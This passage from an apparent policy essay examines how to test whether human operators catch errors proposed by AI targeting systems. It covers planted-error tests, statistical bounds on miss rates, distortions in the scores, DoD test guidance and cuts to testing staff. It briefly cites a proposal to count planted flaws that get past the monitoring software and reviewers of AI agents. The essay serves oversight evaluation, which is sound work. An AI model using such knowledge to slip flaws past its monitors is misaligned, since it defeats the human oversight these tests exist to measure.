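All these measures give operators a better chance of noticing a mistake, but an army still has to test whether operators notice. Testers can mix proposals they know to be wrong with correct ones and measure the share of wrong proposals that the operator stops. For example, they might label a tractor as a rocket launcher, or propose an attack on a tank parked beside a hospital.

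Airports already use this method in threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' luggage. Screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of the planted threats, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they resume work if they score below a minimum.

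*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for people who review the activity of AI agents. The measure is the number of planted flaws that get past both the monitoring software and the reviewers.

#### How many errors to plant

An operator who misses a share *m* of errors has a (1 − *m*)ⁿ chance of catching all *n* planted errors, provided the catches are independent. If the operator misses 5 percent, the chance of catching all 60 in a test is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. A perfect score on 60 therefore makes a miss rate above about 5 percent unlikely, but a rate of 4 percent remains quite possible.

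Drug researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three for side effects that have not appeared in a trial. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, if no events occur among *n* patients, the upper limit of the risk at 95 percent confidence is about 3 ÷ *n*. The same rule applies to missed errors:

| Planted errors | Errors missed | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence |
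|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | 8% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |

Showing that an operator misses fewer than 1 percent of errors takes about 300 planted errors, all of them caught. If the operator misses one, the test needs about 470.

Measuring how often an operator misses errors takes a lot of time. If an operator judges 30 proposals an hour and testers plant an error in every twentieth, 60 errors take 40 hours and 300 take 200. Ten operators could get through 300 errors in 20 hours each, but the result would describe the group rather than each operator. An operator who misses 5 percent of errors has about a one in five chance of catching all 30 of theirs. Testers also need a separate count for each kind of error, because catching 60 mislabelled tractors doesn't show that an operator will notice a hospital.

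#### What can distort the score

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no side effects does not prove there are none, and researchers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. Testers who plant errors should also ask how thorough their test is, because planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. When Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate a sample of planted images, they judged that 34 percent contained visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 percent for threats added to trays of loose items but only 8 percent for those added to bags. Operators might learn to recognise a fake image without getting better at recognising a wrong target.

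Planted errors also change how people perform. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter that appeared in 10 percent of displays. Students found it significantly more often when the researchers added 50 extra trials and showed them the answer after each. The letter appeared in half of the extra trials for one group and in all of them for the other. Later experiments suggested that the extra trials helped by making the target seem more common, and only if the planted targets closely resembled the real ones.

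Regularly planting errors for a weapons crew to catch could therefore be a safeguard as well as a test. But the crew's score applies only while the planting continues, because operators may catch fewer errors once it stops.

Planting errors would be riskier in combat than at an airport. The software would have to ensure that an approved fake could never trigger an attack, and an operator who mistook a real proposal for a test might approve it carelessly. Exercises and simulators avoid both dangers, but they do not reproduce the fear and fatigue of combat.

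Testers also have to plant errors before the software decides what to show the operator. In the invented example of 1,000 detections, the software sent the operator only 12 of its 20 errors. An operator who caught all 12 would score 100 percent, even though the operator and the software together would have caught only 60 percent of the errors. The measure in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* avoids this problem by including flaws that the software never passes to a person.

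An operator can get a perfect score by rejecting every proposal, so testers should also count wrong rejections. They should also find the cause of a low score. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) identifies three conditions for catching errors: the error must be detectable, the person must be able to detect it, and the available intervention must work. If every operator misses the hospital because the map leaves it out, the army needs to correct the map, since more training will not help.

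#### Why interventions per hour are a weaker measure

Suppose engineers improve the software and the army doubles an operator's workload from 30 proposals an hour to 60, but the operator still stops one an hour. The software could be making fewer errors, or the operator could be less alert. To distinguish between these, the army can plant errors among the proposals and count how many the operator catches. If the operator caught 57 of 60 planted errors before the change and 30 of 60 afterwards, the operator has become worse at catching errors, even if the software has improved.

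Interventions per hour are still worth recording, because the figure takes almost no effort to collect and comes from real operations. A sudden change in the rate is a good reason to investigate. But the rate cannot be used as a passing standard, because nobody knows how many interventions there should have been.

### Test guidance and the staff to apply it

Planted errors would fit into tests that American policy already requires. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict a system's actions, and recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm to the mission. The manual sets no pass mark. It measures workload by how much work the system can handle, although it also calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. It does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, so it would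 not cover a language model that turns spoken orders into instructions for a swarm.

The September 2025 guidebook covers testing earlier in development. It recommends different tests for different human roles:

- If a person approves each action, testers should check that the display allows an informed decision.
- If a person supervises and can intervene, they should check that the machine detects anomalies and alerts the person, and that the person responds effectively.
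- If nobody intervenes, they should check that the machine is reliable and stays within its commander's intent.

The Department of Defense admits in the guidebook that its measures of how people and autonomous machines work together are "not yet comprehensive or mature". Reaction time and accuracy may not be enough to measure this teamwork, and test results can become obsolete if a machine keeps learning in use. The guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, apparently including software like Maven. The department's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) may partly fill that gap, since it tells testers to examine human-machine teaming and whether people's trust matches the system's abilities.

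An example in the September guidebook shows the value of studying person and machine together. Before a flight test, experts analysed how an aircraft's human and automatic controls interacted. The aircraft had already been through the required safety processes, but the experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, including ambiguous procedures for passing control between person and software. Their findings led to 49 changes to the test procedures.

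*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), which concerns civilian regulation, contrasts simple checklists with experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a weapon has a veto button, but not that operators press it at the right time. Experiments give better evidence but need researchers with experience of empirical methods and user studies.

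The Pentagon has cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing. Hegseth ordered the office's reorganisation in May 2025. A breakdown in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, shows 89 civilian posts before the order, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. Two Democratic members of Congress, in a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cite the same audit but give the starting figure as 126. The office oversaw 265 weapon programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well, and that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were now more likely to reach troops.

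Outsiders can also see fewer of the results. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office removed all its public annual reports from its website. The Pentagon defends the cuts to the office as a way to save money. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that a separate Pentagon division for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The armed services run their own tests and may still be testing operators, but fewer independent specialists are available to notice a poor test.

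The Department of War (2026) also lists testing among the "blockers" to faster use of AI. Its January 2026 AI strategy created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Operational testing has a basis in law, but the detailed instructions for testing people and machines together are largely department policy, so the board may be able to waive some of them.

### Speed, jamming and the cost of caps

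The same strategy tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". An army whose operators pause over each target could lose to one whose weapons attack immediately, and Russia may already be using drones that choose their own targets.

Some safeguards don't slow an army down. Automating movement usually saves time, and a 30-second check matters little if the target is parked. Mistakes also reduce fighting power. Patriot's attack on the F-18 led to restrictions that effectively took the weapon out of the war. But if two groups of drones meet and only one side waits for approval, that side will probably lose more machines, and its government has to decide whether to accept those losses.

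Jamming creates a similar problem. An army can choose targets before the link to the weapon fails, or approve an area in advance if it contains military equipment and no civilians. If it can do neither, it has to give up some attacks to keep a person in control. An opponent that accepts more civilian deaths would still carry out such attacks.

Caps on decisions could also cancel the saving in staff. The Army hopes that Maven will support a thousand targeting decisions an hour. If each decision takes two minutes and operators are busy 70 percent of the time, that would take 48 operators, more than twice the cell of 20 people in the Army's exercises. But 48 is still a small fraction of the 2,000 people in the 2003 cell, because most of the saving came from faster searching and copying. If a cap cancels the entire saving, the saving probably came from spending less time on each target.

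### Missile defence and attacks on people

Human approval is hardest during a mass missile attack. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute, an operator has three seconds for each, and delay may kill the people the weapon is protecting. Minimum times and hourly caps for approvals make no sense in this case. The operator can instead decide when to turn on automatic fire, in which direction and against what kinds of track, then watch it and stop it if something looks wrong.

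Giving operators a veto, rather than requiring them to approve each attack, is easier to justify for missile defence than for attacks on people. A missile has nobody on board, and firing at a decoy by mistake wastes an interceptor but kills no one. A missile's speed and path help to identify it. The defenders know which area they are protecting and can try to keep friendly aircraft out. An army attacking people on the ground can more often wait and choose when to attack. Whether it may attack a particular person can depend on whether that person is wounded, surrendering or taking part in the fighting, which software cannot determine from speed or shape. Accepting a veto for missile defence is therefore consistent with requiring individual approval for attacks on people.

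Automatic fire can be unsafe even in a weapon described as defensive, as Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft showed. Narrower criteria for identifying missiles would have helped, and so would limiting automatic fire to actual missile attacks.

Testers could add friendly aircraft to a simulated missile attack and count how often the crew stops the system before it fires on those aircraft. Some of these tests should come at the end of a long, quiet watch, because a real attack may come then too.
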